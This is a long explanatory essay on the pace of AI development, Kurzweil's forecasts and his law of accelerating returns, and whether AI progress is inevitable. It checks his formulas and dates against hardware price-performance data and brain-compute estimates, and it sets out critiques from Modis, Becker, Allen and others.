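# The pace of AI development, Kurzweil's forecasts, and whether AI progress is inevitable

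## The three disputes over speed, dates and inevitability

People disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is developing, when it will reach certain thresholds, and whether anyone could choose a different course. Pace is the rate at which a stated measure of AI changes over time, such as systems' test scores, the price of running them, or the share of firms that use them. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will pass a defined threshold, most often some version of "human-level". Calling a development inevitable means claiming that it will happen by a stated date under every choice people could realistically make. People can hold almost any combination of views on the three, and many arguments go wrong because someone treats evidence on one as if it settled another.

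The best-known forecaster to take a position on all three disputes is Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist and inventor. He led the development of the first software that could read text in any ordinary typeface, used it in a 1976 reading machine for blind people, and joined Google in 2012 to work on language. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that technology improves exponentially and that nobody can stop the trend. He predicted that AI would reach human intelligence by 2029 and that people would have merged with their machines by 2045, an event he calls the singularity. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. In a 2025 lecture, according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that human intelligence after the merger "will expand a millionfold".

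### Where "singularity" came from

The word "singularity" predates Kurzweil. In mathematics, it means a point at which a function stops being well behaved, often because its value goes to infinity, as 1/(T − t) does when t approaches T. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the term to history in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines or give a date. Later writers usually credit von Neumann with the phrase, though Ulam's wording doesn't make clear which of the two men used it. Just before that sentence, Ulam reports that von Neumann had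 nearly the opposite worry, that humanity's interests might change and its scientific curiosity might die out.

The idea of machines that design better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good had used the image of an explosion as early as 1959. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought someone would probably build one within the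 twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't refute the argument, because none of its steps depends on when the first machine arrives.

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, combined the two ideas at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reserved the word "singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. He saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Largely on that basis, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

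He also thought it was unstoppable, if it was possible at all. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Even governments in deadly fear of the outcome would not halt progress towards it, though people might still set the initial conditions and so influence how it turns out. Vinge's short paper covers pace, date and inevitability together, and later writers have often done the same.

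### Taking the claims apart

Predicting a date requires an estimate of how far there is to go as well as a rate of progress. Vinge's paper describes a 1992 workshop where researchers disagreed about how far the largest computers of the day fell short of the human brain in raw power. Some thought the gap was at most a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. Even if both camps had agreed that computing power doubles every two years, their dates for closing the gap would have differed by about 46 years. A factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, or 20 years, while a factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years.

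People who agree that advances in AI are inevitable can also disagree about how soon they will come. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. Bans and barriers, they write, "only delay the inevitable". Their essay gives no date, and the three do not agree on one. Erdil and Barnett discussed their differences earlier that year in a podcast, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025). In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil defended an estimate of about thirty years until AI can do all the work that people do remotely, and Besiroglu said he would shorten that by five years, or by a fifth. Both consider the outcome inevitable, but they expect it decades later than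 Kurzweil does.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a different distinction. He thinks people can choose how carefully they build AI and, within limits, how fast, but cannot realistically choose to go without it. In January 2026 he called the passage that humanity was entering "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer and that companies must slow down. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

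Others who expect rapid progress think more is open to choice. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an international deal with China. He would resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as the competition permitted.

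The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their work, quotes at length a passage in which they stress how slowly and uncertainly people took up earlier technologies and give institutions a large role in what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about slowness and Amodei about speed, because their claim is mostly about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, and his is about what the newest models can do.

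| Position | Who holds it | Speed or date | What people can still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and inevitable | Kurzweil | Exponential progress; human-level AI by 2029 | How to handle the risks |
| Slow but certain in the end | Erdil, of Mechanize | About 30 years to automate all remote work | At most a delay |
| Fast, with the speed open to choice | Amodei | Sharply faster since mid-2026 | How fast and how carefully to build |
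| Fast, with a pause possible too | Lifland | Rapid progress unless governments act | Speed, including an international slowdown |
| Slow and open to choice | Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow, uncertain adoption; no date | The course that institutions give it |

The definition of inevitability above includes a date because the claim can hardly be refuted without one. If full automation has not arrived by 2060, or even 2160, a proponent can always say it is delayed. With a date attached, a long enough delay refutes the claim, so Barnett and colleagues concede quite a lot when they grant that barriers cause delays. How much they concede depends on how long the delays are. Amodei has proposed forbidding companies to use a significantly more capable model to improve later models until 60 to 90 days have passed. Lifland modelled such a rule, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027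 and covered every small improvement. He found that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays are small, and the model's uncertainty is wide. They hardly matter to someone who asks only what the world will look like in 2100, but they matter to Amodei, because he believes that even an extra year or two spent on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

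### What "human-level" means

The oldest threshold in use is the Turing test. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and decides which is which. If judges cannot reliably tell, the machine passes. Turing guessed that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes of questions.

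When a machine first passes the Turing test depends on how the test is set up. Five minutes of conversation with a random stranger is far easier to pass than several hours with a specialist who knows the habits of chatbots, and years may separate the first machine to pass each version. Kurzweil's date of 2029 assumes a demanding version. A program that can hold a conversation might still be unable to carry a project through a week of setbacks.

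Under a stricter standard, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most mental work, arrives only when a system can perform as well as skilled professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. When Patel asked about AI that could stand in for a remote worker, Besiroglu answered that the date depended on whether the system had to do everything people can do remotely or only most of it. Erdil replied that he meant literally everything. His date therefore depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which a forecaster who accepts "most" can leave out.

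The same problem arises with looser terms such as "agent". In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that AGI was still a decade away, and that the supposed "year of agents" would more likely take a decade too. The day before, the software developer Simon Willison had accepted that 2025 was the year of agents. Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy was using a different definition, in which an agent is something like an employee or an intern one would hire. The two could therefore differ by a decade on when agents would arrive without disagreeing about what any existing system could do.

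A third threshold is the full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do the whole job of building better ones. It looks narrower than AGI but matters because of Good's argument. Lifland distinguishes it from general competence. His "Superhuman AI Researcher" is as good as the best people at AI research and automates all of it, while his "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. In principle, a system could meet the first standard and still be bad at legal work. Even this threshold is not sharply defined. Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, describes a spectrum that starts with models writing code to filter data, which companies have used for years, and ends with models that build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. He thought AI could not yet do the latter but might be able to in the near future.

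### Shapes of growth

Forecasters on every side extrapolate from curves, and four shapes recur. Each quantity in the table starts at 1. The linear one gains 1 every year, and the exponential one doubles every year. The double-exponential one doubles in the first year, and its number of doublings per year then rises by 10% annually. The S-shaped one almost doubles each year at first and approaches a ceiling of 1,000. Its formula is 1000/(1 + 999 × 2^−t), where t is the number of years.

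| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double-exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 25 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 210 | 60 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 2,770 | 204 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 62,800 | 506 |
| 14 | 15 | 16,384 | 264 million | 943 |

Kurzweil complains that people "think about linear growth" when the growth is exponential. The table shows how large the resulting error can be. Someone who saw the exponential column rise from 1 to 4 in two years and drew a straight line through those points would expect 16 in year 10, but the column reaches 1,024. Most charts of computing progress use a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line. Double-exponential growth still curves upwards on such a chart. Neither curve reaches infinity at a particular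 date, so neither has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil uses the term for a rupture in human life, which he dates to 2045.

His complaint does not help with the last column. For six years the S-curve stays within 6% of the exponential, and in the sixth year it still grows by a factor of 1.94 while the exponential doubles. Few measures of AI are exact enough to show such a gap. By year 10 the S-curve is at half the exponential's value, and after that it has little room left to grow. The early figures would also give little indication of how high the ceiling is. If it were a million instead of a thousand, the two columns would stay close for about ten years longer.

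To tell them apart in time, a forecaster needs some idea of what drives the growth and what might run out. Vinge, for example, wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would have failed to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain the trend. In that case he expected some very powerful machines, but none that would ever "wake up".

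## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on a general theory of how technology improves, which he set out in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Some engineers see Moore's law as little more than a goal that the chip industry set itself. Kurzweil thinks it is a recent example, limited to chips, of a much older pattern of growth that will continue after Moore's law ends.

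### The premises

His argument has four premises.

1. (Feedback) An evolutionary process uses the results of one stage to produce the next. Engineers design new computers on the computers they already have.
2. (Growing returns) As a result, the "returns" of the process, such as speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially.
3. (Growing resources) As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.
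4. (Succession) Any one method supports exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential. Another method then takes over, and the growth continues.

Kurzweil uses "evolutionary" literally, for both biological evolution and technology, which took over once a species appeared that could make tools. The first steps of life took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. By 2001 a "paradigm shift", a change in the basic method of doing something, took only a few years. "Order" increases throughout, and *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) defines it as information that fits a purpose. The general law is hard to check because order in this sense has no unit, but it is easier to check for computing, where speed and price can be measured.

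Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The line curved upwards even on a logarithmic chart, because computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He also reports exponential curves for computer memory, DNA sequencing and communications.

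The succession premise is Kurzweil's reply to the objection that exponential growth always runs out of something, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. He agrees that this happens to every method, and writes that Moore's law is an S-curve, as were the methods before it. But as a method nears its limit, money moves into research on a replacement, which is usually already selling in some niche. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer shrink them and keep the vacuum, and by about 1960 the transistor had a strong market in portable radios. The successive S-curves then add up to one continuing exponential. Kurzweil considers the resources behind this growth "relatively unbounded", since they are the better tools that each stage provides for the next and the ingenuity of people in changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy limit computing, but expects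 no one to come near that limit this century.

Four successful replacements are decent evidence that a fifth is possible, but they don't guarantee that it will be ready in time or improve as fast as the method before it. The feedback premise doesn't guarantee this either, because good tools make it easier to find the next method if there is one but don't affect whether there is one.

### The model and its solution

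Kurzweil attached a small mathematical model to the essay. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, W is the stock of knowledge about how to design and build computers, t is time, and C1 and C2 are constants. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed:

V = C1·W

W = C2·∫V dt

The second equation means that dW/dt = C2·V. Substituting the first equation into it gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W0·e^(C1·C2·t), where W0 is the knowledge at the start, and V follows the same curve multiplied by C1. (In the essay Kurzweil runs the integral from zero and leaves out the starting stock. Read literally, that makes W zero at the start and zero for ever after. He put W0 in when he revised the model for the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating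 Returns Revisited* (2005).)

This version has a constant doubling time, whereas the doubling times in his data were shrinking. So he adds N, the spending on computation, which grows exponentially at a rate g of its own: N = N0·e^(g·t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is dollars spent times speed per dollar:

W = C2·∫N·V dt

Differentiating, and substituting for V and N, gives

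dW/dt = C1·C2·N0·e^(g·t)·W

Write k for C1·C2·N0 and divide both sides by W. The left side is then the growth rate of knowledge, and it rises exponentially:

(1/W)·dW/dt = k·e^(g·t)

Integrating from 0 to t gives

ln W = ln W0 + (k/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1)

and therefore

W = W0·exp[(k/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil claims, because it has an exponential inside an exponent. The solution printed in the essay, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), with four constants, is not one, though Kurzweil calls it that too. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the expression reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential of t squared, whose growth rate rises linearly. If the rate is 10% in year 10, it is 20% in year 20 and 40% in year 40, while a rate that doubles every decade would reach 80% by year 40. The appendix gives a true double exponential instead. The algebra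 mistake doesn't damage the argument.

The assumption that V is proportional to W matters far more. The roboticist Hans Moravec had explored the alternatives in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* before Kurzweil wrote his essay. Proportionality gives an ordinary exponential. If speed rises as any power of W above 1, such as 1.1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. In a follow-up, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec found that a logarithmic boost to the feedback gives a double exponential without a singularity. Kurzweil considers the same family of equations in his appendix and rejects the infinite solutions because matter and energy are finite. If speed rises more slowly than knowledge, growth is no longer exponential. With V proportional to the square root of W, knowledge grows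 only as the square of time.

Kurzweil calls the assumption of proportionality conservative because, he argues, independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Someone who thinks useful ideas become harder to find would set the exponent below one, and nothing in the model determines which view is correct.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most striking figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He gets there by assuming that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He doesn't print the sum, but one can reproduce it by counting each whole decade at the rate it reaches at its end:

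10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same rule yields his other well-known figure, a century of progress in 25 years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. When a Nobel laureate told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of progress, but replied that this progress would take only 25 calendar years.

Both figures overstate progress, because a smoothly doubling rate doesn't jump to its final value at the start of each decade. Integrating 2^(t/10) over a hundred years gives about 14,800 years of progress, and a century's worth takes about 30 years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years from 2000, and the next twenty only seven. Smooth doubling gives 12.5 and 6.6 years, and the end-of-decade rule gives ten and five, so he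 evidently did not keep to one rule.

None of this matters much to his case, because on either rule ten doublings give the twenty-first century 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth. The claim that the rate doubles every decade is much more doubtful. *How Much Progress?*, a Princeton CITP blog post, points out that doubling every decade means growth of about 7% a year, and that a quantity that has always grown at that rate adds as much in its latest decade as in all the time before. On that assumption, humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992.

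Kurzweil replies that the acceleration has itself accelerated, so doublings took longer in the past. This answers the objection for the Stone Age but not for recent history, where the figures are his own. He estimates that the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate, and he expected the same amount again by 2014. The twentieth century brought powered flight, antibiotics and the electronic computer. It is hard to think of a measure by which the fourteen years after 2000 match that, and Kurzweil doesn't offer one.

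### What $1,000 was supposed to buy

For computing he does commit himself to a formula, which he fitted to the twentieth-century machines and printed in both the essay and the appendix. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
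| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.91 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.88 years |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 0.66 years |

The value for 2023 is the one he equates, in the appendix, with the computing capacity of a human brain.

The fitted curve has the shape the model predicts, so it can be used to calculate g, the model's growth rate of spending on computation. The fit implies that spending grows 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% a year. Actual spending grew much faster. Kurzweil describes an industry that consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and took in more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005. Even if those early projects had cost a billion dollars a year, which is a very generous guess, spending would have grown about 12% a year. The formula therefore matches the model in shape but implies a very different effect of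 spending. If the rest of the model is right, most of the extra spending must have gone into sustaining the curve's growth rather than accelerating it.

The value for 2026 can now be compared with real hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. A bit-operation count is the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 32 bits, the standard precision that Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses for its chart, gives at most 4.4 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000. The same $1,000 buys at most 1.8 × 10^14 with 8-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10^14 with 4-bit numbers.

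The low-precision figures are the fairer comparison, because Kurzweil specified that from 2000 on he was counting the simple operations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations. His 10^17 is still about 300 times the 4-bit figure and about 2,500 times the 32-bit figure. The chips Google designs for itself do better, at about 4.5 × 10^14 8-bit operations for $1,000, but Epoch AI prices those at what Google pays to have them made. All these figures are theoretical peaks, and real workloads run slower.

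On a curve this steep, a factor of 300 amounts to only seven to eight years, since the formula gives the 4-bit figure for 2018. Kurzweil also made a more cautious forecast in the main text of his 2005 book, which, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, puts 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s. That doesn't fit the formula in its appendix. A blog post, Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, reports that Kurzweil's own later data showed a shortfall of two orders of magnitude in 2023.

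The gap is also widening. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Under the formula, it doubles in less than eleven months. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics processors in general, the type of chip that does most AI work, and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI chip, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, whereas the formula implies roughly a 770-fold improvement between 2016 and 2025. At 49% a year, $1,000 would buy 10^17 4-bit operations per second in about 2040.

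These doubling times are close to the one Kurzweil reports for 1950 to 1966. Price-performance is still growing exponentially, but without the second exponential, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. Higher spending has instead increased the amount of computing power bought. Spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose from under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so buyers were getting about 40 times as much computing power per quarter, mostly because they were spending more.

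### After Moore's law

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when the features of a transistor would be just a few atoms wide. Whether it did depends on how the law is defined. The science writer Adam Becker asked Tsu-Jae King Liu, dean of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of Intel's board, about this for his chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Liu said the law has stopped if it refers to the falling cost of a transistor, because that cost has risen in the most recent generations. If it refers to the number of transistors in the most advanced systems, she said, that number still doubles about every two years because manufacturers now stack transistors and chips on top of one another. She expects density to keep rising as layers are added, though not exponentially.

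Kurzweil expected the replacement to be three-dimensional circuitry, and he thought carbon nanotubes were a promising material for it. He was right about three-dimensional circuitry, but chips are still made of silicon. Much of the remaining improvement has come from specialising chips for fewer tasks. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the growth partly to higher transistor counts and better manufacturing and partly to designs specialised for AI. Further gains came from shorter number formats and from tensor cores, which are circuits built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The gains from shorter formats follow a small S-curve of their own, since going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and only two more would reach a single bit.

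So growth continued after flat transistors stopped shrinking, as the succession premise implies, but it didn't keep accelerating. It is also unclear what would have counted against the premise. If any mixture of stacking, specialised circuits and shorter numbers qualifies as the next paradigm, then "another method takes over" only restates that growth continued. A stronger version is that each new method keeps the doubling time falling, but chip prices since 2016 are evidence against it. Becker goes further and calls Moore's law a case of diminishing returns, because holding the pace steady took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

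### Milestones, and Modis's S-curve

Outside information technology, Kurzweil's evidence for the law is mostly a list of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event occurred, using logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line. Becker complains that the points are hand-picked. The list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the periodic table, among others, and its biological entries are mostly steps leading to humans. He suspects that the pattern arises because people remember recent history in more detail than distant history.

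Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had hand-picked events to suit his theory. He combined fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and got the same line, somewhat thicker. This answers that charge well but does little to answer Becker, since the compilers of all fifteen lists were looking back from about the same date.

In a caption, Becker mentions a further problem with the line. On those axes, a straight line with Kurzweil's slope means that the wait after each event is a fixed fraction of how long ago the event happened. If the fraction is a half, for example, the events fall 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, getting closer together without limit as they approach the present. They would therefore converge on whatever year the list was compiled, not 2045. If the waits had instead halved every decade,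 which is the rate Kurzweil gives for recent times, the line on the same chart would bend steeply.

Some of Kurzweil's data come from one of his critics, the physicist Theodore Modis. Modis supplied two of the fifteen lists and condensed thirteen lists into 28 clusters of events, which Kurzweil plots to support his argument. Modis thinks the clusters lie on a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, his fit put the peak rate of change around 1990, so the rate should be falling by now. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review requested by a journal, Modis (2005) faulted Kurzweil's book for lacking precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty.

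One of the loose terms is the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, which Kurzweil thought technology was just reaching. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) objects that an exponential has no such point. A yearly doubling charted over ten years seems to take off around year seven. Over twenty years, the same curve looks flat at year seven and seems to take off around year seventeen.

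Modis, who has studied chains of S-curves himself, accepts that one curve follows another. He disputes that the chain makes a smooth exponential, because he finds periods of slow growth between curves. Kurzweil would reply that the next method is already working in its niche when the old one levels off. Chip data support Modis on a small scale. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But Modis's objection needs an estimate of how long the lulls last, because a forecast that runs for decades could still hold after an eighteen-month lull but not after one of twenty years.

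In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2013) calculated that if change were exponential, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. His count, like Kurzweil's, depends on a judgement of what qualifies as a milestone. A historian in 2100 might find one in those years that nobody recognised at the time, but is unlikely to find a century's worth in 2025. Modis's own curve puts the next milestone around 2033, four years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, and he thinks it could well be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

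## From computing power to human-level AI by 2029

To predict when human-level AI will arrive, Kurzweil needs two premises besides an accurate forecast of computing power. The first is an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, which determines when machines will match it. The second is a reason to think that once machines are that powerful, people will have software that makes them intelligent. By his formula, $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in 2023, six years before his date for human-level AI, so he expects the software to take until 2029.

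### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil multiplies three round numbers. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each neuron has on average about 1,000 connections, and each connection, where he thinks most of the processing happens, performs about 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil had some grounds for calling this figure "conservatively high", since Moravec and others had suggested that efficiently simulating a brain region takes only about a thousandth of the computing its neurons could in theory perform. The last factor in the estimate is the least certain, because nobody knows how many calculations it takes to match the work of one connection.

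His main defence is that the exact figure hardly matters. His price-performance formula reaches 2 × 10^16 in late 2023 and 2 × 10^18 in the middle of 2029. If his estimate is a hundred times too low, his forecast slips by only about six years, because a hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings and by then each doubling takes less than eleven months. If it is a million times too low, the forecast slips by about sixteen years. But these delays depend on how fast price-performance improves. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, a hundredfold increase would take more than eleven years.

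Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a far more detailed estimate for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Arguments from Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, had prompted the investigation. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and mainly estimated how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. As checks, he scaled up from artificial systems that do roughly what the retina or visual cortex does, and calculated how much computation the brain's energy supply could support under the laws of physics.

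He found 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second plausible. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21.

The table converts these figures into dates. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought 3.5 × 10^14 operations per second at 4-bit precision. The last column starts from that figure and adds 49% a year. Counting 4-bit operations could make the dates too early, since some of the brain's work may need more precision.

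| Operations per second | Whose figure | Year $1,000 buys it, on Kurzweil's formula | Year $1,000 buys it, at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end of the plausible range | 2013 | Before 2026 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 2019 | 2028 |
| 2 × 10^16 | Kurzweil | 2023 | 2036 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end of the plausible range | 2025 | 2040 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, under 10% that the task needs more | 2036 | 2063 |

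Under Kurzweil's formula, computing power grows from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain in twelve years. At the measured rate, this takes about 23 years, so the choice of brain estimate matters more than Kurzweil supposed.

A wrong estimate of the brain's calculations per second moves the forecast date along the same curve. It is harder to predict the effect if calculations per second are the wrong unit, because the brain then has no place on that curve. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. A computer also has to store information and move it to its processors, and his understanding is that this, rather than arithmetic, is often what limits brain models. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he lacked the memory to store 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. If memory is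 the bottleneck, the forecaster needs a price curve for memory, which may have a different slope, and no price curve can predict the date if computers lack the right organisation.

The $1,000 budget is also arbitrary, and anyone willing to spend more can match the brain's estimated computing power sooner. Carlsmith lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion and could perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second in 2020. That is twenty times Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, but nobody knew how to make Fugaku do what a person can do.

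### Copying the brain

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and describes two main ways to get the software. In one, which he covers in a single paragraph, engineers would train large neural networks (programs made of many simple units with adjustable connections, loosely modelled on neurons), combine them with other methods, and teach them to understand language. The machines could then read all of the world's literature. The other, which he discusses over several sections and calls "the most compelling scenario", is to copy the design of the brain.

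Researchers would first slice and image frozen brains, then use improved hospital scanners, and from around 2030 send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living brain. They would use the scans to work out how each type of neuron behaves and how each region is wired, and express each region as an algorithm. Engineers could then improve the algorithms and run them on circuits ten million times faster than neurons. Kurzweil's best example was Lloyd Watts's model of a large part of the human hearing system. The model had five parallel pathways, based on research on specific types of neuron, and could locate and identify sounds in real time.

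Again citing exponential trends, he expected complete maps of the brain's neurons and connections in the 2020s. Scanners were improving with each generation, and critics of the Human Genome Project had wrongly calculated that it would take thousands of years, based on the speed of sequencing at the time. The blood-cell robots would arrive slightly too late for 2029, but he didn't strictly need them, because he thought brain regions were so repetitive that engineers could work out how they functioned without recording every detail.

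The weak step is going from brain scans to algorithms. Better scanners might well produce data at an exponential rate, but people won't necessarily understand it at that rate.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this step in *Technology Review* in October 2011. Kurzweil answered in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long extracts from both sides. Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would not come by 2045. Running today's software faster won't produce one, they argued, so someone has to create much better software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the rest of their argument as a choice between three methods:

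1. (Understanding) Scientists could work out in detail how the brain produces thought. They have barely begun, and would need a massive acceleration to finish by 2045.
2. (Duplication) Engineers could copy a brain from scans. But a scan shows where the parts are, and a working copy also requires knowledge of how they behave.
3. (Building from scratch) Programmers could create something equivalent without reference to the brain. AI research seemed far from this and wasn't improving exponentially.

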